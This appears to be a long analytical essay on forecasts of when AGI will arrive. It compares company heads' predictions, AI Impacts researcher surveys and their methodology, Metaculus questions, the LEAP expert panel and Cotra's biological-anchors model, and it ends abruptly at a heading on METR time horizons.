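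A forecast is weaker evidence when the forecaster has a motive to make it, though the motive doesn't make it false. In an invented example, a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI will arrive within three years. A company head would announce this 80% of the time if his evidence pointed to it, and 60% of the time if it didn't, because the announcement helps him raise money. Hearing it should raise the reader's estimate only to 25%. If a scientist with nothing to sell would announce it 80% of the time if the evidence pointed to it, and 20% of the time if it didn't, hearing it from the scientist should raise the estimate to 50%.

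Most forecasters have something at stake. Marcus has a reputation as a critic to protect, and LeCun's company is developing a rival method. Safety organisations also raise money, and urgency helps them do it. Gizmodo made this point about Christiano's warnings, though it thought it would be cynical to stop at that explanation. Hinton gave up his job at Google to speak freely, which counts in his favour. It also helps to check whether somebody held a view before they stood to gain from it. Legg published his 2028 forecast the year before he co-founded DeepMind, so the company's interests can't explain it.

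Readers can also check whether a forecaster says things that could hurt the business. In 2026, Amodei, Altman and Musk all called for slower development of the most advanced AI, which would be an unusual way to promote it. Freedom Bunker offers a more self-interested explanation, that rules slowing AI down would also hold back competitors who give their models away.

Inside knowledge is the best reason to listen to company heads despite all this. They see models months before the public does and know what the next training run will cost. This should help them most with forecasts for the next year or two, and Amodei's 2023 forecast may be an example. It helps much less with forecasts for 2035, and Musk's 2024 forecast was wrong even though he was running an AI company when he made it. Outsiders also can't check what company heads know. Christiano complained in Toronto that companies hold the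 most important data. He said that three researchers from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had spent weeks at Anthropic examining private data and reached a conclusion similar to his, but couldn't publish the results.

Definitions can also change while the date stays the same. Legg's 2009 forecast was for human-level AI. His 2025 forecast was for "minimal AGI", which only has to do the mental tasks that people can typically do, and which he expects before AI that matches the most exceptional human thinkers. If a system that meets the 2025 definition appears in 2028, his 2025 forecast will have been right, but the date in his 2009 forecast will arguably have been too early. Huang said in March 2024 that within five years AI would pass any test people take, and suggested that this might be called AGI. By that definition, AGI may arrive sooner than he predicted.

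At Davos in January 2025, Amodei said that AI might be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2027, or not much later. He added that it would be "eventually better than all humans at everything, even robotics", but gave no date for this.

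## What surveys of AI researchers find

A survey sent to everyone in a defined group can also reach researchers who would never publicly predict a date for artificial general intelligence. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys of people who publish in leading AI journals and conferences. It has kept the questions almost identical, so readers can see how opinion has changed.

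### Four rounds of one survey

The table shows the year by which respondents collectively gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform workers at every task (HLMI) and in every occupation (FAOL).

| Answers given | Invited | Respondents | Response rate | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,634 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| Summer 2022 | About 4,300 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | About 20,000 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
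| December 2024 | 19,874 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The dates for the first three rounds are those in Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. AI Impacts published the fourth round only in September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and the Hungarian business site Portfolio reports its dates. (The 10% counts 2,052 replies, some of which came from people whom AI Impacts had invited by mistake and then excluded.)

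Researchers' forecasts put HLMI 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away at the end of 2024. Forecasters before and after 2000, by contrast, tended to keep AI a fixed number of years away. Nearly all of the change came after 2022. The forecast date moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, and 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT's release between the 2022 and 2023 surveys is an obvious possible explanation. AI Impacts also began inviting authors from six publication venues instead of two in 2023, but Grace and colleagues found that the new groups held similar opinions to the old ones, so the broader sample doesn't explain the jump.

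The 2042 estimate comes from answers that were more than 18 months old when published. The respondents answered before FrontierMath's Tier 4 existed, let alone before any model had solved it. They might well give an earlier date now, but nobody has asked them again.

### Two ways to ask the same question

AI Impacts asks half of its respondents how many years it will take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90% (the fixed-probabilities framing). It asks the other half how likely HLMI is within 10, 20 and 40 years (the fixed-years framing). Someone with a settled opinion should give answers that fit the same probability curve under either framing, and because the survey assigns the framings at random, the two halves should agree on average.

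In a 2023 survey, AI researchers who named years forecast high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) sooner than those who named probabilities. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives the raw medians for each half of the sample. Those who named years gave 5 years for a 10% chance of HLMI, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. Those who named probabilities gave 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 50% within 40.

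Grace and colleagues combined the answers separately for each half of the respondents. The date for a 50% chance was 2040, 17 years ahead, among people who named years, and 2057, 34 years ahead, among people who named probabilities. The published date of 2047 combines the two.

Nobody has established why asking for probabilities and asking for years produce different answers. One plausible reason is that sceptics can write 0% when asked for a probability, but have to name a year when asked when the chance will reach 90%. The years on the form may also influence what range respondents consider reasonable, but neither explanation establishes which half of the respondents gave the more credible answers.

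The 17-year difference between the two framings is larger than the 13-year shift between 2022 and 2023. The shift is still meaningful, because every round uses both framings and any bias they introduce should be about the same each time. Grace and colleagues also compared the two rounds using only respondents who named years, and found a change too large to attribute to chance. Even the half of the 2023 sample with the later forecast expected HLMI in 34 years, compared with 37 for the whole 2022 sample. So the surveys are better evidence that researchers have brought their forecasts forward than that HLMI will arrive by any particular date.

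### From three answers to one date

Each respondent gives three points, each pairing a year with a probability. The analysts turn thousands of these points into the 2047 estimate by fitting a curve to each person's points and then combining the curves.

For the first step, AI Impacts uses the gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at zero today and climb towards 100%. Each curve is controlled by two numbers, one that sets its shape and another, the scale, that stretches it along the time axis. A curve with a shape of 1.5 and a scale of 16.9 years closely fits the median answers above, giving 10% at 5 years, 50% at 20 and 88% at 50.

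A curve with two adjustable numbers can't pass through every set of three points, though, and some of the fits are bad. In one case that Adamczewski shows, the respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years and the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which removes practically all of the respondent's doubt. He redid the analysis with curves that pass through all three points exactly, and the combined result hardly changed, so the bad fits aren't what produces the dates.

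How AI Impacts merges the curves matters much more. For each future year, it averages all the respondents' probabilities, and the headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50%. Averaging the years themselves would not work well because a few respondents give enormous numbers. The mean answer for an even chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70.

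One could also take the median probability for each year instead of the mean. Suppose five people put the chance of FAOL by 2050 at 0%, 1%, 5%, 60% and 95%. The mean is 32% and the median is 5%. If their answers for 2150 are 3%, 70%, 95%, 99% and 100%, the mean is 73% and the median is 95%. The mean curve rises sooner because a few people give high probabilities for early years, then flattens because a few still give low ones for later years. Adamczewski finds this pattern in every question he examines. He prefers the median, but says he has "very low" confidence that it is an improvement.

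Choosing how to combine forecasts is especially awkward for full automation of labor (FAOL) because opinion is split into camps. Adamczewski finds that the fitted probabilities for 2080 and 2100 cluster near 0% and near 100%. An average of 50% therefore means that the two camps roughly balance, not that the typical researcher thinks the chance is 50%. When he reruns AI Impacts' method, the average probability of FAOL reaches 50% in 2110, near the published 2116, but doesn't reach 80% until 2843. Hardly anyone has a view about 2843. The average takes that long because a minority of the fitted curves stay low for centuries.

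Adamczewski's preferred analysis pools the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight and takes the median. It gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He recommends quoting the 20% and 80% dates rather than the 50% date, and showing how much respondents disagree. For 2048, the middle half of answers ranged from 1% to 60%.

That range seems to me the most useful result in his analysis. The 2073 date is harder to interpret. Pooling the HLMI and FAOL forecasts is sensible if the two terms describe one event, but if respondents understood them as different events, 2073 is not a forecast of either.

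### Every task by 2042, every job by 2098

Since jobs are made of tasks, full automation of labor (FAOL) should arrive no later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Yet respondents put FAOL after HLMI, by 75 years in the 2016 survey, 104 in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024. AI Impacts put the two questions to different people (1,714 for HLMI and 774 for FAOL in 2023), so no respondent had to reconcile the two dates. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, and according to Portfolio the cause was still unclear after the 2024 survey.

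One difference between the questions is that only the HLMI question tells people to assume that scientific activity continues "without major negative disruption". Someone answering about FAOL might be allowing for a war or a long ban on AI. This can explain only a small part of the gap. In 2023 the median answer was 30% for HLMI within 20 years and 2% for FAOL. For disruption alone to turn 30% into 2%, respondents would have to think that a disruption bad enough to stop FAOL was about 93% likely in that time, which very few people believe.

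The order of the questions is a more likely explanation for the gap between the forecasts for full automation of labor (FAOL) and high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated. AI Impacts then asked them to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, and to estimate when that would happen. So they had just pictured the hardest job they could think of when they reached the FAOL question. People answering about HLMI had no such exercise, and may have pictured a typical task rather than the one hardest to automate.

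Respondents may also picture different things when they read "task" and "occupation". To a machine-learning researcher, a task is often something with a data set and a score. "Occupation" suggests a whole person at work, dealing with customers, exceptions and blame, and perhaps with unions and licences, although respondents were told to ignore adoption.

Grace and colleagues derived a third estimate from the same survey. They asked researchers how much of the way to human level their own area of AI had come since they started working in it, then extended that pace into the future. The median projection reached human level in 19 years, close to the 24 years for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in 2023 and far below the 93 for full automation of labor (FAOL). But the projection is for individual areas of AI research, and progress in an area such as image recognition doesn't establish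 when a machine could do a nurse's job.

If the order of the questions is the main cause of the gap between the two dates, the FAOL date should get more weight than the HLMI date, which is the reverse of the usual reading. A claim about *every* task depends on the last task that machines learn to do, and the FAOL questions, unlike the HLMI ones, prompt respondents to look for that task. I wouldn't conclude that 2098 is right, since researchers who think carefully about when AI could replace surgeons may still know little about surgery. But the later date deserves more attention than it gets. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cite the 2023 survey and found that seven reported a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six of the seven gave only the HLMI date, and none gave only the FAOL date.

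AI Impacts could run an experiment to help separate these explanations. It could ask some people about full automation of labor (FAOL) without first showing them the list of jobs, and ask others about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) after having them name the hardest task they can think of.

### Who is missing

Nine in ten people invited in 2024 didn't reply. AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that such response rates are normal. It cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median rate of 26%, and an expected rate of around 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A recent survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues, which was 50% larger than the 2023 round, had a response rate of 4%.

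A normal response rate can still produce a biased sample if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. AI Impacts tries to limit this bias by paying respondents, sending many reminders and keeping the invitation vague. In 2023, invitees knew only that the survey was about "the future of AI progress". About 95% of those who answered at least one question that year finished the survey.

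The survey also collected details of people who hadn't replied. Women took part at about two thirds of the overall rate, but they were only about a tenth of those invited. Even if their predicted dates differed from men's by as much as 20 years, the average would shift by less than a year. People who had studied as undergraduates in Asia replied at 84% of the overall rate. They expected HLMI earlier than others did, so a balanced sample would probably give a slightly earlier date.

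A more serious problem is that the survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading companies. The survey team thinks so, Portfolio reports, because these companies publish less and less in the venues from which AI Impacts draws its list. Researchers at these companies see new models first, and they also seem to expect faster progress. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and found the academics more sceptical than the company researchers about explosive growth. Twenty-five interviews can't show how large the difference is across the field, but its direction is what one would expect. Including more company researchers would bring in better information, but they also have more to gain from optimism.

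AI Impacts' list leaves out other people who could help answer a question about every task. None of the six venues specialises in robotics, and AI Impacts didn't ask surgeons, plumbers or shop managers what their work involves. Hinton's mistake about radiologists came partly from not knowing what radiologists do. Thousands of researchers could share the same kind of mistake, and surveying more of them wouldn't correct it.

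### Milestones that came early or late

The surveys also cover narrower achievements, and some of the predicted dates for these have passed. In 2023 AI Impacts asked about 39 tasks, and around 250 people answered about each one. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to.

The largest surprise so far is in mathematics. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that in the December 2024 round, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous unsolved problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem. Formal validation could take several years, but if the proof holds, it came about 28 years before the median date.

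AI also learned to write high-school essays earlier than researchers expected. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first survey, gave 2026 as the expected date, but ChatGPT was producing passable essays by the end of 2022. Respondents to the 2023 survey expected that by 2028 AI would be able to build a payment-processing website from scratch and fine-tune a language model by itself. AI probably reached both of these milestones early too.

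Forecasts for physical jobs, however, moved later. Researchers surveyed in 2016 expected machines to be able to do a truck driver's job by 2027. Those surveyed in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates than the 2016 group for truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople. Of the four occupations, only "AI researcher" moved earlier. Forecasts also moved later for 15 of the 18 narrower tasks that appeared in both 2016 and 2023. Some of that shift may come from how the survey is designed, because AI Impacts keeps a task on the list even if AI may already have done it, and people asked "how many years?" tend to write a number above zero.

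Researchers don't seem to base their date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) on their dates for narrower tasks. Between 2022 and 2023, their dates for 32 such tasks moved earlier by an average of one year, while their date for HLMI moved earlier by 13 years. Apparently, their general sense of how fast AI was progressing had changed.

This makes the early results in mathematics hard to use for forecasting HLMI. They show that researchers underestimated AI on tasks where a computer can check the answer, which is relevant to forecasting the automation of AI research. But the date of HLMI depends on the last tasks to be automated. Those are probably physical tasks, for which researchers' past forecasts were too optimistic.

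### Whether the experts agree with Hinton

Hinton claimed on Newsnight that almost all experts believe it is "just a question of when". A survey that allows people to answer "never" tests that claim. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran such a survey in 2012 and 2013. They polled four groups: attendees of a conference on the theory of AI, attendees of two AGI conferences, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited AI researchers. Of the 549 people they contacted, 170 replied.

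Müller and Bostrom asked respondents by what year they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Two people answered "never" for 10%, seven (4%) for 50% and 28 (16.5%) for 90%. Nearly everyone therefore thought the chance would eventually reach 50%, which supports Hinton. But one in six thought it would never reach 90%, and "just a question of when" expresses at least that much confidence. The survey also set a lower standard than Hinton's, since a machine that only equals a typical worker in most professions hasn't exceeded human intelligence. And people who attend a conference on AGI are unlikely to think it unachievable.

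For a 2025 report, a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people, most of them academics, and 76% thought that scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This contradicts company heads who expect AGI soon from larger versions of their current systems. Some critics also cite the figure against Hinton, but it is compatible with his view. A researcher who expects a new idea within 15 years could agree with the AAAI majority and still give HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2042.

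The AI Impacts surveys don't offer "never" as an answer, but the raw answers from 2023 give some indication of how many respondents might choose it. Among those asked to name a year by which there would be a 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), about 85% named one within the next century. This probably overstates their confidence, because the question format encourages respondents to name a year. The result still fits Müller and Bostrom's finding that outright disbelief is rare. HLMI by definition exceeds human workers, and the median respondent gave a 60% chance that AI would be *vastly* better than people in every profession within 30 years of HLMI.

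Researchers disagree about when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive and about the prospects for full automation of labor (FAOL). The middle 70% of respondents put the chance of HLMI within 40 years anywhere from 10% to 95%. The median respondent gave FAOL a 10% chance within 50 years, and at least 15% of respondents gave it no chance. Sarma and colleagues warn that selection may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about their field, which makes those zeros more striking. Hinton is right that few experts think machines will never surpass human intelligence, but the experts he appeals to are divided on whether machines will be able to do every human job this century.

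## What forecasting platforms and expert panels say

AI Impacts surveys researchers who know a great deal about AI, but few of them have a record as forecasters. Two other projects track forecasters' accuracy. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, anyone can register, make forecasts, revise them at any time and earn points for accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of experts alongside superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate predictions.

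### How Metaculus arrives at a date

Metaculus users answer a "when" question by spreading probability over future dates. According to the site's FAQ, the community forecast averages each user's latest curve, with more weight on newer ones. If the forecasts are numbered from oldest to newest, the nth gets a weight proportional to e^√n. The headline date is the median of the averaged curve.

About 1,800 people had answered the site's best-known AGI question by July 2026. With that many forecasts, the formula gives the newest 100 about 70% of the weight. This lets the forecast date respond quickly to news, but it also lets a few dozen people move it, and their views may differ from those of the other 1,700.

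Sarma and colleagues report that the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. They warn that the site's criteria are easier to meet than many definitions of AGI.

### What would count

Metaculus has two main questions about AGI. It first published the easier one as *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, and later changed "artificial general intelligence" to "weakly general AI". A single system has to be able to do four things:

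- Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for conversational programs.
- Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a machine can use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to.
- Reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
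- Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

Four specialised programs joined together don't qualify. The system should be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem. A public demonstration or a confident, credible statement from the developers would settle the question. If people dispute the claim, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses vote on it. The answer is then the date somebody first publicly described the system, even if the vote comes much later.

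The harder question, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test that allows images and audio and has judges who are told to ask difficult questions. The system must also assemble a detailed model Ferrari or an equivalent from written instructions, average 90% on the multiple-choice exam MMLU with no subject below 75%, and solve 90% of interview-level programming problems on the first try.

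Frontier models now do well on tasks like the exam and the programming problems. They would probably struggle with the model car, given how few dishes the best language models got into a simulated dishwasher. The second date is therefore largely a forecast about robots' dexterity. A machine could meet every condition and still be unable to do a nurse's job.

### Why the nearer date keeps receding

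| Date of forecast | "Weakly general AI" | "First general AI system" |
|---|---|---|
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | July 2032 |
| Late October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | October 2032 |

The August date for weakly general AI comes from *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2020), a Metaculus question by a user called Anthony. The October date comes from a later forecast on the same question. The July 2026 dates come from Metaculus' list of questions on AGI.

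Over eleven months, the median forecast for the arrival of weakly general AI moved sixteen months later. During the same period, the best score on ARC-AGI-2 rose above 90%, and AI systems were solving some of FrontierMath's hardest problems. Forecasters seem to have become more pessimistic about timing even as they watched AI improve rapidly.

They probably didn't. As with Alexander's forecast, the median moves later when early dates pass without AGI. In August 2025 the middle half of the community forecast ran from 9 January 2026 to June 2030, so a quarter of the probability was on earlier dates. Linear interpolation between the published points puts about 36% of the probability before 26 July 2026. If forecasters had learned nothing since August except that no system had qualified, rescaling the remaining 64% would put the new median at the 68th percentile of the old forecast, around July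 2029. The actual median was August 2028, eleven months earlier. The calculation is rough, partly because the group of forecasters had changed by July, but it suggests that the median moved later because time passed, and that progress in AI kept it from moving further.

Another problem is that the criteria depend on tests that hardly anyone has a reason to run. The Loebner contest last took place in 2019, and companies have no commercial reason to have their flagship models spend 100 hours on an Atari game from the 1980s. The limit on SAT exams in the training data is a bigger problem, because developers train frontier models on huge amounts of web text, which almost certainly contains more than ten of them. On a literal reading, a model could therefore fail however good it is at mathematics.

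Forecasters therefore have to guess whether a developer will bother to make the claim and how strictly the judges will read the rules. One trader on a play-money prediction market bet against *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* because of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and the requirement for a unified system. When that market opened, the median forecast on Metaculus was 18 October 2025.

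Under the rule about dates, if the judges decided in 2029 that a model from 2026 had met all four conditions, the correct answer would be 2026. A forecaster who thinks GPT-6 Astra could already pass should therefore put a lot of probability on the past. Another forecaster with the same view of Astra will give a later date if they predict when the question will be settled.

The median forecast for the harder question drifted less. It moved eleven months later by October 2025 and then eight months earlier, ending about three months later than it started. This question is the more useful of the two for judging whether AI will match humans at every task, because it at least includes some manual work.

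### A panel of experts

The Forecasting Research Institute started its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in the summer of 2025. The panel includes computer scientists, people who work in the AI industry, economists and policy researchers. The same surveys go to 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. LEAP runs monthly and sometimes asks the same people a question again, so a change in the answers can't simply come from a change in who replied.

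Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, find that most of the panel's forecasts fall far short of what the heads of AI companies warn about. They also find that disagreement between experts accounts for only about half of the variation in the forecasts. The other half comes from each expert's own uncertainty, which would remain even if they all agreed.

In April and May 2026, the panel forecast AGI using the Forecasting Research Institute's standard, which requires a system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) specifies that the system must be commercially available, cost at most five times as much to run as the human, and outperform the human on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation. A system could therefore meet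 the standard for every occupation while still failing at a tenth of those tasks in each.

Panellists estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panellists will agree that such a system exists, and the year this will happen if it does. The median expert answered 80% and 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, assuming that it happens. The superforecasters' medians were 80% and 2047.

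The Institute's median forecast of 2050 for AGI assumes that AGI arrives this century, a condition its own heading omits. The chance that it does is 80%, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. The overall chance is 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. The unconditional median is the date when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (50% / 0.8). That is halfway between the conditional figures for 2050 and 2065, so the date is about 2057. For superforecasters, the overall chance is 40% by 2047, so their unconditional median is also later than 2047.

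These figures are approximate, because the median of a group's products isn't necessarily the product of its medians. Suppose three experts put the chance of AGI this century at 95%, 80% and 40%, and the chance that it comes by 2050, if it comes at all, at 20%, 80% and 50%. The two medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But multiplying each expert's own two answers gives 19%, 64% and 20%, with a median of 20%. The real error is probably much smaller, since people who are confident that AGI will come also tend to expect it soon, and there is no error if both answers put the experts in the same order.

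Most panellists agreeing that AGI exists is also different from AGI existing. Experts might take years to agree, as the reaction to Astra suggests. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a related problem with an earlier question. Panellists predicted what share of the 2030 panel would choose "rapid" to describe AI progress, but LEAP's report presented the result as the probability of rapid progress. If every panellist was certain that progress would be slow but expected a fifth of the 2030 panel to choose "rapid", the report would have given rapid progress a 20% probability, which none of them believed. The AGI question avoids this error because it asks for a probability.

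Even allowing for this, LEAP's date is surprisingly late. The researchers in AI Impacts' last survey gave 2042 for machines that outperform workers at every task, including physical ones. LEAP's experts gave a later date, even though they answered more than a year afterward and their question excluded physical work. The strict comparison with top professionals may explain some of the difference, but is unlikely to explain all of it.

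### How earlier forecasts turned out

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters made forecasts and tried to change each other's minds. Forecasting stopped on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By the time the Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to the actual outcomes in AI.

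| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it badly. But the four failures aren't independent, because one mistaken belief about how far language models would get in three years could have produced all of them.

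Experts underestimated progress on at least one AI benchmark even after ChatGPT's release. In late 2025, LEAP's median expert predicted that the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% within weeks of the survey closing, about five years earlier than the median expert had predicted.

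A note at the end of the same post makes this jump look less dramatic. The section had 15 problems, so 33% is five of them. The four best earlier models had solved only one each, but together they had solved three different problems, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the total solved by AI. On a test this small, the score can rise sharply without much change in what AI can do.

In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, the median expert expected the length of the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% reliability to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That length was 1.5 hours when the survey opened and had reached 3.1 hours by 8 May.

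### From benchmarks to AGI

These groups have consistently underestimated progress on benchmarks, even after they had every reason to correct for it, which justifies moving the 2050 date for AGI earlier. But the benchmark errors can't be used to work out how much earlier. Shortening the wait for AGI as much as the wait for 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro would mean that AGI had arrived in 2026, which almost nobody on the panel would accept.

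Benchmarks are also a biased sample of what AI has to learn. As with the AI Impacts surveys, early success on tasks whose answers a computer can check is poor evidence about the last jobs to be automated. The same forecasters in the tournament were too optimistic about two technologies that require physical infrastructure. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to remove at least 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the total was 0.01 million.

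Superforecasters seem to have raised their expectations of AI. In 2022 the tournament asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, and superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance by 2050, compared with 46% from the only five domain experts who answered. Four years later, LEAP's superforecasters give about a 40% chance by 2047, slightly higher than its experts. The questions differ, so the comparison doesn't show exactly how much superforecasters changed their minds. But LEAP also repeated a question word for word about AI's overall importance by 2040, and over nine months superforecasters raised their forecasts about twice as much as experts did.

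In the tournament, forecasters' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-run risks, so listening only to the most accurate ones wouldn't have favoured either the worried or the calm. Superforecasters have also shown their skill mostly over periods much shorter than the more than 7,000 days until 2047. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a 2015 study found that they judged events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. (The same article reports that an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, in September 2026.) 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five groups of forecasters and finds that all of them have brought their dates forward and that none is especially reliable.

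The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. Its superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists, and its domain experts gave 9%. If he does, the superforecasters will have been much more wrong about AGI than about any of the benchmarks.

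## Forecasts from trends and models

Surveys and panels mostly collect dates without the reasoning behind them, which a quantitative model makes explicit. The forecaster chooses something measurable, such as the computing power used in training, estimates how much of it AGI would need, and extends the trend to that point. The resulting date is unreliable if the inputs are wrong, but readers can check each input later to find the error.

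### Biological anchors

The best-known forecasting model of the early 2020s came from Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Her 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, tries to estimate when "transformative AI" might arrive. She meant an AI model so capable that running many copies of it would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Such a model might still be unable to do some tasks that humans can do.

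Cotra treated computing power as the main bottleneck. She measured it in FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as one multiplication. Training GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP. To estimate how many a transformative model would need with 2020 methods, she asked how much computation had gone into "training" the human brain, the one system known to have general intelligence. Epoch AI lists her six estimates, which she called anchors, and the weight she gave each.

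| Anchor | What she counted | FLOP needed | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that learns within about 17 minutes whether a change helped | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | A network with the brain's processing power and as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
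| Neural network, medium horizon | The brain-sized network, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covered the possibility that every anchor was too low. The horizon matters because a network trained to predict the next word gets feedback after each prediction, while one trained to run a company may have to process months of events for each piece of feedback.

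Next, Cotra projected when somebody could afford that much computation. She assumed that the price of computing would halve about every two and a half years and that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the richest country. For each future year, she then calculated the probability that the affordable amount exceeded the required amount, which was about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

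A simplified version of the calculation starts with the medium-horizon anchor, which is 3 × 10^11 times GPT-3's computation. If effective compute, the measure Aschenbrenner used, grows 3.6-fold a year, closing that gap takes about 21 years, which gives a date of 2041. Cotra's own date was later because she expected growth to slow and gave weight to larger anchors.

Cotra's biggest mistake was the growth rate. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander reports a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared her forecast with Epoch AI's data. Her figures implied growth of about 3.6-fold a year, but actual growth was 10.7-fold. She was nearly right about prices and spending, but she assumed algorithms would become 1.3 times as efficient each year, and they became about three times as efficient. At the higher growth rate, the gap in the simplified version closes in 11 years,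 in 2031.

Cotra had relied mainly on one study of how much less computation newer networks needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. Matching AlexNet was easy by then, and efficiency improves faster on tasks at the frontier. She wrote that she had spent less time on this component than on any other. By 2022 she had moved her median forecast to about 2040. Tom Davidson, who added the effect of AI speeding up AI research, got 2043 in 2023. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, the result was 2030.

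Critics mostly attacked the anchors. To reach 10^41, for example, Cotra assumed that about 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one computed as much as a nematode worm. Eliezer Yudkowsky saw no reason to think anyone could work out what an AI needs from such numbers, and expected a new method to make the calculation irrelevant. The blogger Nostalgebraist thought the elaborate model depended on a few guesses, above all that computing would keep getting cheaper.

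Yudkowsky's objection is reasonable, since engineers don't have to repeat evolution's work. But the anchors affected the date less than one might expect. They differ by a factor of 10^13, and growth of 3.6-fold a year would cover that gap in about 23 years, while 10.7-fold growth would cover it in under 13. Alexander adds that the high and low anchors roughly cancel out, so keeping only the middle one hardly changes the answer. Nostalgebraist's criticism has held up better, because he also singled out the thin evidence on algorithms.

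Holden Karnofsky accepts most of the specific criticisms but argues in Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that the method is useful for setting limits on plausible dates. Even as a set of limits, it was too confident about the near term. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research pointed out that Cotra used single values for important inputs, and that using ranges would have given early dates more probability.

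### How METR measures a time horizon

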